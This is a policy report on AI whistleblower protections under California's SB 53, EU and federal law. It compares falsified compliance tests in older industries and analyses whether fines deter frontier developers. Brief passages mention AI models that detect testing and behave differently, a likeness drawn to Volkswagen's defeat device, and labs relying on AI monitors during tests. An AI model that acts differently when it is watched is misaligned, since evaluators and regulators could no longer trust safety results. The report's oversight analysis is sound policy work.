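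He then calls the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. His tip is useful because it specifies the date of the test, where the company stores the results, the date of his warning and the names of the people who read it. He does not hand over any files. SB 53 protects employees who disclose "information" but leaves unclear whether they may copy confidential documents to do so.

The Attorney General's staff compare the tip with the published report and framework, then subpoena the results file, the chat thread and every draft of the report. California says OpenAI answered a request with blog posts. A company would find that harder to do if the request named a specific file, because a judge could easily see whether it had complied.

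Once the documents arrive, the case no longer depends on the engineer. The results file shows that the published score was misleading, and the chat thread undermines the company's claim of good faith. The state may never need to call him as a witness, which helps protect his identity and avoids an argument about his motives.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives its widest protection to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The next section, which FindLaw reproduces, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or using a contract or policy to prevent one.

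The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

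That list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An engineer who confides in an evaluator stationed at the company may therefore have no protection under this section. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said they were fired over contacts of this kind, though OpenAI disputes that.

Only large frontier developers must provide the anonymous channel. They must send the person who made the disclosure a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must also share disclosures and responses with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported concern has used the channel properly, but has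 no retaliation claim under the section if the company identifies and punishes them.

In a retaliation suit, the employee must first show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the developer's action. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief, such as keeping the employee in their job, if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The court must consider whether the developer's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

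A recent dispute shows why the burden of proof matters. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53's rule could force a company to prove its account in such a case, but it probably would not have applied here, because child-safety concerns do not usually involve a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

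### Who is left out

Most engineers at an AI company are probably not covered employees, though the boundary is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security. The Labor Code's whistleblower provisions count theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only a loss of property, whereas the reporting duty requires death or injury. An engineer who protects model weights therefore has a good argument for being covered.

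Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct to a government agency or to a manager with authority over the employee. The law covers a report that the company lied about a test or violated its framework, but not a report of a danger that breaks no law.

This leaves a gap for bad testing, which does not in itself violate SB 53. Suppose an engineer thinks the biology test was too weak, but the company promised no better test in its framework and reported the score honestly. If he isn't a covered employee, he has no violation to report. If he is, he needs reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger, and the company never ran the test that might have given him evidence of one.

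Contractors have even less protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models. The Legislature removed them from the bill in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public. SB 53 also does not expressly cover former employees, who may feel freer to talk. In November 2026, California's expert panel proposed extending the protections to both groups, CalMatters reported. That might still leave out the employees of an outside evaluator.

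### The European and federal routes

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and to answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A tip could help the office write a precise information request.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. If someone reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. The directive also protects people who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. These protections work through the national laws of EU member states.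 An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but she would probably have to rely on American law if her employer dismissed her.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with five co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to the Senate's labour committee. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

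The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and let them report to Congress as well as to regulators. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses in it. It protects reports of legal violations only when the law is federal, so reporting a breach of California's SB 53 would not qualify on that ground. It also protects reports of a substantial danger, but only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it, and a company could cite almost any response as a defence. The bill would probably not cover employees of independent evaluators, even if they saw a developer report only its most favourable results.

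| Person with information | California law now | EU directive, where it applies | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who tests models for biological risk | Yes, for violations of law and catastrophic dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer on an unrelated product | Yes, for violations of law only | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes | Yes |
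| Former employee | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | No protection against the developer | Probably | Probably not |

### OpenAI and its staff

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only illegal conduct.

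SB 53 addresses part of their complaint, because covered employees can now report some dangers that break no law and a developer can't use a contract to stop them. In *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues advised AI companies that they might need to rewrite their nondisclosure agreements. But the act would not protect an employee who warned the public, as Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do.

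California's November 2026 lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up about safety, KPBS reported. Florida had made a similar claim in June, alleging that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). In the reply to California that the Associated Press quoted, OpenAI defended its response to the Hugging Face attack in general terms and did not address the claim about employees.

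Neither state has proved its allegation. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that AI could escape human control. Some employees have therefore been willing to speak, but that does not show whether others felt able to report a particular test.

Current and former employees may also hesitate to approach advocacy groups because a company could subpoena their communications. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and the Midas Project that demanded, among other things, their communications with former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI denied it and said the subpoenas were part of its litigation with Elon Musk.

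### How well tips work

The best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and credited employees with 17 per cent of the detections, auditors with 10 per cent and the US Securities and Exchange Commission with 7 per cent.

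Financial rewards seemed to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where an employee can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The comparison was not an experiment, and health-care workers may see more of the evidence, such as false bills. The sample also omits undiscovered frauds. The economists found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous suits.

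Since 2010, the SEC has had a reward programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In the year to September 2024, it awarded $255 million to 47 people. It received about 25,000 tips that year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Tips that earned no award may still have been useful, since cases take years and many useful tips lead to sanctions of $1 million or less. But a reward programme needs staff who can sort through a large number of tips.

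### Whether to pay for tips

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The main argument for a reward is that they make large sacrifices for the public's benefit. In the frauds that Dyck and his colleagues studied, 82 per cent of the employee whistleblowers who were publicly named said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

Opponents of whistleblower rewards worry that employees will bypass internal channels, or let a problem grow in the hope of a larger award. The SEC addresses the first concern by letting employees report internally and keep that report's date if they come to the agency within 120 days. The second concern is more troubling for AI safety, because a dangerous model could reach the public during a delay of a few months. Rewards might also make people on test teams less willing to discuss their mistakes openly with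 one another, which they need to do.

A reward modelled on the SEC's would be too small under SB 53. A 30 per cent share of the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. Compensating whistleblowers for what they lost seems better. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover equity explicitly, because courts have not settled whether an employee who suffers retaliation can recover unvested shares. Such compensation would give employees no reason to wait for a bigger violation.

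### Obstacles that remain

Anonymity offers little protection when few people know the reported information. If six people worked on the biology test, a report about 40 incomplete answers must have come from one of them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the source. The Attorney General's hotline must keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review, but the caller has less assurance after that. The institute's objection that the official channels do not guarantee confidentiality is therefore too harsh on the hotline. An employee on a work visa may also have to leave the country if the company dismisses them, and a court order for back pay would not fix that quickly.

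Tips can also be wrong. An engineer who saw the 40 incomplete answers might not know that another team had fixed the fault and repeated the test the next day. The law rightly protects him if his belief was reasonable, but a regulator that publicly accused the company before checking the records would unfairly damage it and make the next tip easier to dismiss.

The agency receiving a tip needs someone who can understand it. A message saying that testers used a 512-token limit instead of 4,096 means little to a lawyer without technical help, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that both the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services need specialist expertise. Even an official who understands the tip may lack the power to act. A covered employee can lawfully warn the Attorney General about a dangerous model whose developer has broken no law, but the Attorney General has no clear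 mandate to intervene in that case. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised yearly report on the covered employ­ees' disclosures that the office has reviewed.

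## How falsified compliance tests were uncovered in other industries

Companies in several older industries have falsified tests that regulators relied on. In five well-documented cases, involving car emissions, animal experiments, generic drugs, crash safety and building insulation, courts and official inquiries established how the companies did it and who discovered it. These cases show which checks missed the deception and which eventually exposed it, but they are not evidence that any AI developer has falsified a test.

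### Volkswagen's engines

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States. The car must stay within pollution limits while it follows a fixed driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory. The nitrogen oxide limit for Volkswagen's diesel cars was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official emissions test. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car turned its emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to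 2016, with emissions up to 40 times the limit.

The EPA did not find the software in its routine checks. Manufacturers ran most of the follow-up tests on cars already in use, and the agency tested only a few dozen cars a year in its laboratory.

The discovery came from outside. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both had passed the official cycle in California's laboratory. The worse of the two had emitted only 0.022 grams per kilometre there, so even its best result on the road was about

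15 × 0.043 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 30 times

what it had emitted in the laboratory. A cold engine could not explain the gap, because the engineers started their road tests with the engine already warm. The third car met the limit except on steep rural roads, so a modern diesel could clearly do much better.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating or name the cars, which WVU Today (2015) later identified as Volkswagens. A fault could equally have explained their figures. The California Air Resources Board investigated. Volkswagen recalled cars in December 2014 and claimed to have fixed the problem, but the board retested them and still found high emissions. According to the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company admitted cheating in September 2015, after state and federal officials demanded an explanation.

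Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of multi-billion-dollar settlements with the government. A week after accusing the company, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for software that cheats emissions tests and warned manufacturers that it might require extra tests. ICCT (2014) described a European Commission working group that was already preparing an on-road emissions test a year before the scandal, so the scandal had less influence on Europe's adoption of that test than people often assume.

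### Industrial Bio-Test's animal studies

Companies seeking approval for a drug, pesticide or food additive had to submit animal safety studies, and many hired Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, to do them. Rosner and Markowitz estimate in *“Ashamed to Put His Name to It”* that the laboratory ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 per cent of all those done in private American laboratories.

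Many of the animals died before producing a result. Schneider's *Faking It* describes a room that staff called the "Swamp", where a faulty watering system installed in 1970 sprayed the cages with cold mist. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* reports that government inspectors later found incomplete data and wholly fabricated records. The fabrication probably went on for several years before 1976, but nobody has established exactly when it began.

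In April of that year Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the American drug regulator, the FDA, looked at a study of the painkiller naproxen that the laboratory had done for the drug company Syntex. A whistleblower had recently drawn attention to Syntex. The study seemed unrealistic to Gross, so he visited the laboratory twice and obtained the raw data, which he needed to show what had happened.

The indictment in *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois) charged the laboratory's president and three other men under federal false-statement, mail fraud and wire fraud laws. A jury convicted three of them in 1983. One of the convicted men had also worked for Monsanto, a major client. The laboratory went out of business.

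The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in June 1979. A laboratory must write a plan before each study, put one scientist in charge, and keep the raw data and specimens. A quality assurance unit, whose staff do not work on the study, must check it. The FDA may inspect the laboratory, and if the laboratory refuses, the agency will not consider the study. An AI law could copy that last rule fairly easily by treating an assessment as missing if the developer refuses to show an official the records behind it.

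Good laboratory practice is mainly a system for making studies traceable. ENSSER, a European scientists' network critical of industry-funded testing, objects that the system does not guarantee a study's scientific quality. An AI rule based on it would have the same limit.

Laboratories can also ignore the rules. The FDA Group, a consultancy, describes an inspection that covered 63 studies from 2023 and 2024. The final reports stated that the quality unit had reviewed everything, but only three studies had any record of a raw data audit.

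### Ranbaxy's drug data

A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States must show the FDA that its version is equivalent to the original and remains stable in storage. To check stability, the company tests samples at set intervals over months or years.

Ranbaxy, a large Indian manufacturer, gave the FDA false dates for some of its drug tests. It had tested certain batches weeks or months later than it reported, and had run some tests within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart. Chemistry World's *Company has pleaded guilty to fabricating data and producing substandard drugs* reports that the company also admitted inventing data to support applications for approval. A reviewer who saw only a table of plausible dates and results would have had little reason to doubt them.

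Dinesh Thakur, who managed research information at Ranbaxy, uncovered the practices from inside the company. His 2007 lawsuit began the case that ended in Ranbaxy's guilty plea. Business Standard reports that in 2008 the FDA stopped the company from selling about 30 drugs in the United States, and in 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data. The civil settlement covered conduct from April 2003 to September 2010, so the alleged violations continued for about three years after Thakur sued.

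Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in 2013, including making false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). The company paid $500 million, of which the whistleblower, Dinesh Thakur, received $48.6 million. Jamaica Observer's *Drug manufacturer agrees to US$500 million penalty* (2013) notes that nobody knew whether the drugs had harmed any patients.

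The most direct reform applied only to Ranbaxy. A court order agreed in 2012 required the company to withdraw applications that contained false data, set up an office responsible for the reliability of its data, and pay outside experts to audit its factories. A state might ask a court to impose a similar order on an AI developer, since this one changed how the company produced its evidence as well as punishing it.

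### Daihatsu's crash tests

In Japan, a carmaker must show that a model meets safety and environmental standards before mass-producing it. Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota, ran many of the required tests itself and altered some of the test cars or results. Toyota (2023) disclosed, for example, that Daihatsu had tested the airbags of several models with a different electronic control unit from the one in the cars it sold.

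In April 2023, a Daihatsu employee reported wrongdoing in the company's side-collision tests. Daihatsu confirmed the report by interviewing staff, inspecting vehicles and checking their development history (Daihatsu, 2023). It first admitted problems with four models sold abroad, and in May it found more problems with two hybrids. It then appointed an independent committee, which reported in December.

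The committee found 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines. The oldest case dated from 1989, and the practice became more common after 2014, according to Insurance Journal (2023). An internal report about four models had led investigators to misconduct that government approval had missed for 34 years. The committee published its findings eight months after the employee came forward. At that time, Osaki mentioned reports in *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* that the company faced on-site inspections by government officials.

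Daihatsu suspended shipments of all its models and temporarily stopped production. Its chairman and president later resigned. *Japan Demands Auto Industry Probe As Scandals Threaten Toyota* (Anis, 2024) reports that the transport minister ordered the country's other carmakers to investigate themselves by the end of April 2024 and planned a committee to reconsider vehicle regulation. By June, Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had all reported irregularities. Ordering companies to search old records and report the results takes a regulator little effort, and it worked here even though the companies were investigating themselves.

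### Kingspan's fire test

English building guidance gave designers of buildings over 18 metres tall two main options for the insulation in outside walls. They could use material that barely burns, or show that the complete wall had passed a large-scale fire test known as BS 8414. A pass applied only to the exact wall tested.

In 2005, a wall containing Kingspan's K15, a foam insulation board, passed a fire test. *Witness Statement of Adrian Pargeter* records that the wall was masonry with cement panels on the outside. In 2006 the company changed the foam and began perforating its foil covering, although the foil's supplier had warned that the holes would make a significant difference in a fire. Kingspan kept using the 2005 test to sell K15 for tall buildings of many designs.

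Kingspan soon had evidence that the new version performed worse, because walls containing it failed four tests between December 2007 and June 2008. A Kingspan employee described the first as a "raging inferno", and the laboratory stopped it early because the building might have caught fire. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) established that Kingspan concealed these results from the British Board of Agrément, which certified the product in October 2008. Kingspan also did not tell the board that the version tested in 2005 was obsolete. The inquiry found that Kingspan had deliberately relied on the old test.

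Some specialists had noticed part of the problem much earlier. In 2006, the engineering consultancy Wintech began asking whether a test on masonry was relevant to steel-framed buildings. By November 2013, a specialist at the National House Building Council, which approved many new buildings, had told a colleague that the council should not accept K15 for most of its projects. The council kept accepting it, partly for fear of angering customers.

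Other readers missed more obvious faults. Inside Housing reported that assessors relied on the report of another K15 test in 29 written assessments of proposed walls without noticing that the test had failed.

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. The public inquiry that followed obtained internal emails and test reports and questioned Kingspan's staff. In October 2020 Kingspan withdrew the 2005 test, 14 years after changing the product. In a letter quoted by The Irish News (2020), the company accepted that the K15 made in 2005 "would not be representative" of what it had sold since.

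K15 did not cause the Grenfell disaster. The inquiry blamed the fire's rapid spread mainly on another company's cladding panels. Kingspan says that K15 made up about 5 per cent of the tower's insulation and that contractors used it without the company's knowledge. Kingspan (2021) apologised for failings in its conduct but pointed to 14 successful tests as evidence that K15 is safe in suitable walls. These later tests may show that some walls containing K15 are safe, but they do not make Kingspan's earlier claims true.

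A British public inquiry cannot impose penalties, so these findings did not in themselves result in a fine. In response to the fire, the government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new tall residential buildings in England in December 2018, nearly two years before Kingspan withdrew the test.

The inquiry also found that Celotex, a competitor, had copied Kingspan's marketing. Celotex passed a fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards that the report's text did not mention. A photograph in the report showed the boards, but officials at the National House Building Council did not recognise them. Celotex also tested its insulation's heat retention several times a day and declared only the best figure. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it ran a test five times and filed only the most reassuring score.

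### Which checks exposed the deception

| Company | What raised the alarm | What proved it | What had missed it | Time before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Independent measurements on the road | Repeat tests by California, then an admission | Laboratory certification and routine follow-up tests | About seven years |
| Industrial Bio-Test | An official's doubts about one study | Raw data at the laboratory | Reviews of submitted studies | Probably several years |
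| Ranbaxy | An employee | Company records and a guilty plea | Reviews of drug applications | About four years, to the lawsuit |
| Daihatsu | An employee | Interviews, vehicle inspections and development records | Government approval of each model | 34 years |
| Kingspan | Engineers' questions, then an inquiry after a fatal fire | Internal emails, test reports and testimony | Product certification and building control | 14 years |

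Independent measurement, raw data or an insider was decisive in each case. Reading summaries was more useful than the table may suggest, since Gross and Wintech both noticed problems in documents. Gross could go to the laboratory and ask for its records, but Wintech could only ask Kingspan questions, which the company deflected. A desk reviewer of AI safety reports would similarly need someone with the power to demand the test logs.

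Inspectors who visit a company can still miss falsified tests if they look at the wrong records. Able Laboratories, an American drug maker, passed several FDA inspections before officials discovered in 2005 that it had falsified data on a large scale, according to Chromatography Online (2025). The evidence was in the computer system that processed its test results, so inspectors who relied on printouts could easily have missed it.

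Which safeguard would work also depends on how the test was falsified. Ranbaxy and Industrial Bio-Test invented data, and a duty to keep raw transcripts would make that harder for an AI developer. Kingspan and Daihatsu relied on real tests of products that differed from the ones they sold. A regulator could detect such a substitution in AI by comparing the hash of the tested model with that of the released one. Neither safeguard would have caught Volkswagen, because the car that passed in the laboratory was the same as the car on the road. Engineers found the excess emissions by measuring them under conditions that the car's software did not recognise as a test. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested poses a similar problem, although its developer may not know that it behaves differently under test, whereas Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to cheat.

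These five cases are a biased sample because they include only discovered deceptions. A company would not appear in the table if it falsified a test and destroyed the evidence, or if its regulator spotted a suspicious document and quietly made it repeat the test. The table therefore cannot show which method catches the largest share of falsified tests, and it may understate how well ordinary desk review works.

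Much falsification appears to go undetected. An FDA official quoted by Pink Sheet (2017) described companies that repeated tests until they passed or reported only favourable data, and said he was confident that "there's a lot out there that we're not seeing". When Japan ordered its other carmakers to search their records, five of them found irregularities.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

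Anyone could buy a Volkswagen, attach instruments to its exhaust and drive it across California without the company's permission. Outsiders can test an open-weight AI model in much the same way, but they can only partly test a closed model this way, and they can't test an unreleased one without the company's cooperation.

The engineers in West Virginia also had an agreed quantity to measure. The law set a limit in grams per kilometre, and their instruments measured the same gas that the laboratory had measured. They found emissions 15 to 35 times the limit, which was hard to blame on the test method. AI has no agreed reference test for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, so a developer can respond to a bad re-test by saying the verifier measured something different.

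AI tests are easier to repeat exactly than tests in these older industries. Nobody could repeat Industrial Bio-Test's experiments on the same rats, but a developer that has kept a model checkpoint and its test harness can rerun the original test on exactly the same model years later. Regulators can rely on this only if the law requires developers to keep both.

AI developers are also under less pressure to cheat than Volkswagen, Ranbaxy and Daihatsu, which needed a satisfactory result before they could sell their products. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer sets its own thresholds and can often legally choose an easier test rather than invent data. That could change if California adopts the mandatory standards its expert panel proposed in November 2026, because a developer might then have to meet a standard it had not written.

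## Whether penalties can deter the largest developers

Volkswagen paid billions of dollars for cheating on emissions tests, while a developer that breaks SB 53 faces at most $1 million per violation. The standard way to judge whether a penalty is large enough comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968) he treated offenders as people who compare the expected cost of an offence with what they gain from it. On this model, a penalty deters a company when

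p × F > B

Here p is the probability that a regulator detects the violation and penalises it, F is everything the company would then lose, and B is what it gains by not complying. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million, it will break the law for any gain above $10 million. The model assumes that the company is indifferent to risk and sees no value in obeying the law for its own sake. Many people at AI companies care about safety, so the model fits a ruthless company better than a typical one.

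### Fines as a share of revenue

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts that a blogger obtained and the Financial Times verified (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*). The better-known figure of more than $20 billion is a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. Monthly revenue had reached nearly $2 billion by the end of 2025 (RTTNews, 2026, *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*). An EU fine depends on actual annual turnover, so the audited figure is the right one to use.

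The last two columns show how likely a penalty must be to deter a company that would save $5 million or $50 million by skipping a test.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | p needed if B is $5 million | p needed if B is $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | 0.008% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| Ten New York violations, nine of them "subsequent" | $28 million | 0.2% | 18% | Cannot deter |
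| Maximum EU fine (3% of turnover) | $392 million | 3% | 1.3% | 13% |

A single SB 53 penalty is too small to outweigh either saving, even if the company is certain to be caught. The EU fine would be about $600 million on the $20 billion run rate, which could deter a company from pursuing even the larger saving if the chance of being caught exceeded about 8 per cent.

A fine tied to revenue also rises as a company grows. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A 3 per cent fine would be about $138 million on 2025 revenue and about $993 million on revenue from the first nine months of 2026. California's $1 million cap does not grow with revenue, and in the first half of 2026 Anthropic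 took in that amount about every 16 minutes.

### What a company gains by not complying

The $5 million and $50 million savings are assumptions. The largest gain probably comes from releasing a model sooner, not from avoiding the cost of the test. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week. If delaying a new model for a week cost it 4 per cent of a week's revenue, B would be about $52 million. The lost profit would be smaller, because the company would save some computing costs and might recover part of the revenue later.

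Some evidence suggests that timing matters this much. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in that quarter partly to models that compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. On his reading, the company also tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to competitors unless it automates its own AI research. A developer that believed this would see a delay to an internal model as very damaging, even if no customer was waiting for it.

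California attributes OpenAI's conduct to a similar motive. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on prompts to restrain them. Both methods presumably cost less than human monitoring.

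A developer can gain far more by hiding a bad result than by skipping a test. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer's framework may require new safeguards that take months to build, and a false report avoids that delay.

B also leaves out harm to everyone else. In its complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office argues that governments and businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Becker's approach implies that the expected fine should at least match the expected harm. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 million, so if the chance of a penalty is one in six, the fine should be at least $60 million.

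### How likely a penalty is

Nobody knows how many violations of AI testing laws go undetected, but economists have tried to measure undetected corporate fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in 2001, Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for other scandals. The paper compares how often existing frauds came to light at these companies and at others.

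As an example with invented numbers, suppose investigators exposed fraud at 6 in 100 former Andersen clients but 2 in 100 other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, at least two-thirds of the fraud at the other companies must have gone undetected.

With the real data, Dyck and colleagues estimated that about 33 per cent of frauds are detected in normal times (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 45 per cent). This is an upper bound, because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients may have missed some frauds. The estimate depends on those clients having been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research on the quality of Andersen's audits supports. The economists counted alleged frauds because nearly all such cases settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

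A company that is caught may still escape a penalty. If regulators penalise half of the violations that come to light, which is another assumption, the maximum EU fine on OpenAI's 2025 revenue gives these results:

| Violations detected | p | Expected fine | Deters a $50 million saving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 12% | $47 million | No |
| 33% | 16.5% | $65 million | Yes |
| 45% | 22.5% | $88 million | Yes |

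The uncertainty in the research is enough on its own to change the answer. Delay weakens the fine further. If OpenAI paid $392 million in two and a half years and discounted future payments at 10 per cent a year, the fine would be equivalent to about $309 million today, and p would need to exceed 16 per cent rather than 13 per cent.

Violations of AI testing laws are probably harder to detect than accounting fraud. Listed companies must undergo annual audits, and when a large company's share price falls sharply, specialist lawyers routinely sue and search its financial reports for false statements. Nothing similar happens when a developer runs a weak biology test. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in October that investors did not expect a listing until 2027.

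Some factors, however, make violations easier to detect. Regulators have only a handful of large developers to watch, many employees care about the risks, and groups such as the Midas Project read every safety report. A skipped test or a false result might therefore be detected about as often as corporate fraud. A test that did too little to elicit the model's capabilities would be detected much less often, because the staff who ran it may not know anything was wrong.

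A developer can also lower p by withholding evidence, as California alleges OpenAI did. If the penalty for responding inadequately to a request for evidence is small, withholding it can be cheaper than complying with the testing requirement.

Politics affects whether a regulator imposes a large penalty. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a governor might hesitate to support an order that stopped the company from releasing models.

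### How violations add up

If the chance of a penalty is one in six, the total penalty must exceed $300 million to deter a developer from breaking the law to save $50 million. To reach that amount, California would need to prove about 300 violations of SB 53 at the maximum penalty, and New York would need to prove about 100 violations of the RAISE Act, if every one after the first counted as a repeat. Neither state could realistically prove that many in a case about a few documents and missed tests.

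California's Unfair Competition Law has a much smaller penalty, up to $2,500 per violation, but a single marketing campaign can contain thousands of violations. The state used it against Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary Ethicon had sold surgical mesh with instructions and marketing that concealed serious health risks. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* summarises the count. The trial court found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, and charged $1,250 for each:

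(153,351 + 121,844) × $1,250 = $343,993,750

The company persuaded an appeal court to remove nearly $42 million of this. That part covered conversations with doctors, sponsored meals and health fairs, and the state had no evidence of what Ethicon's staff had said at them. Visits by sales representatives alone had accounted for $17.8 million, according to a breakdown published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month* reports that the remaining $302 million became final when the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

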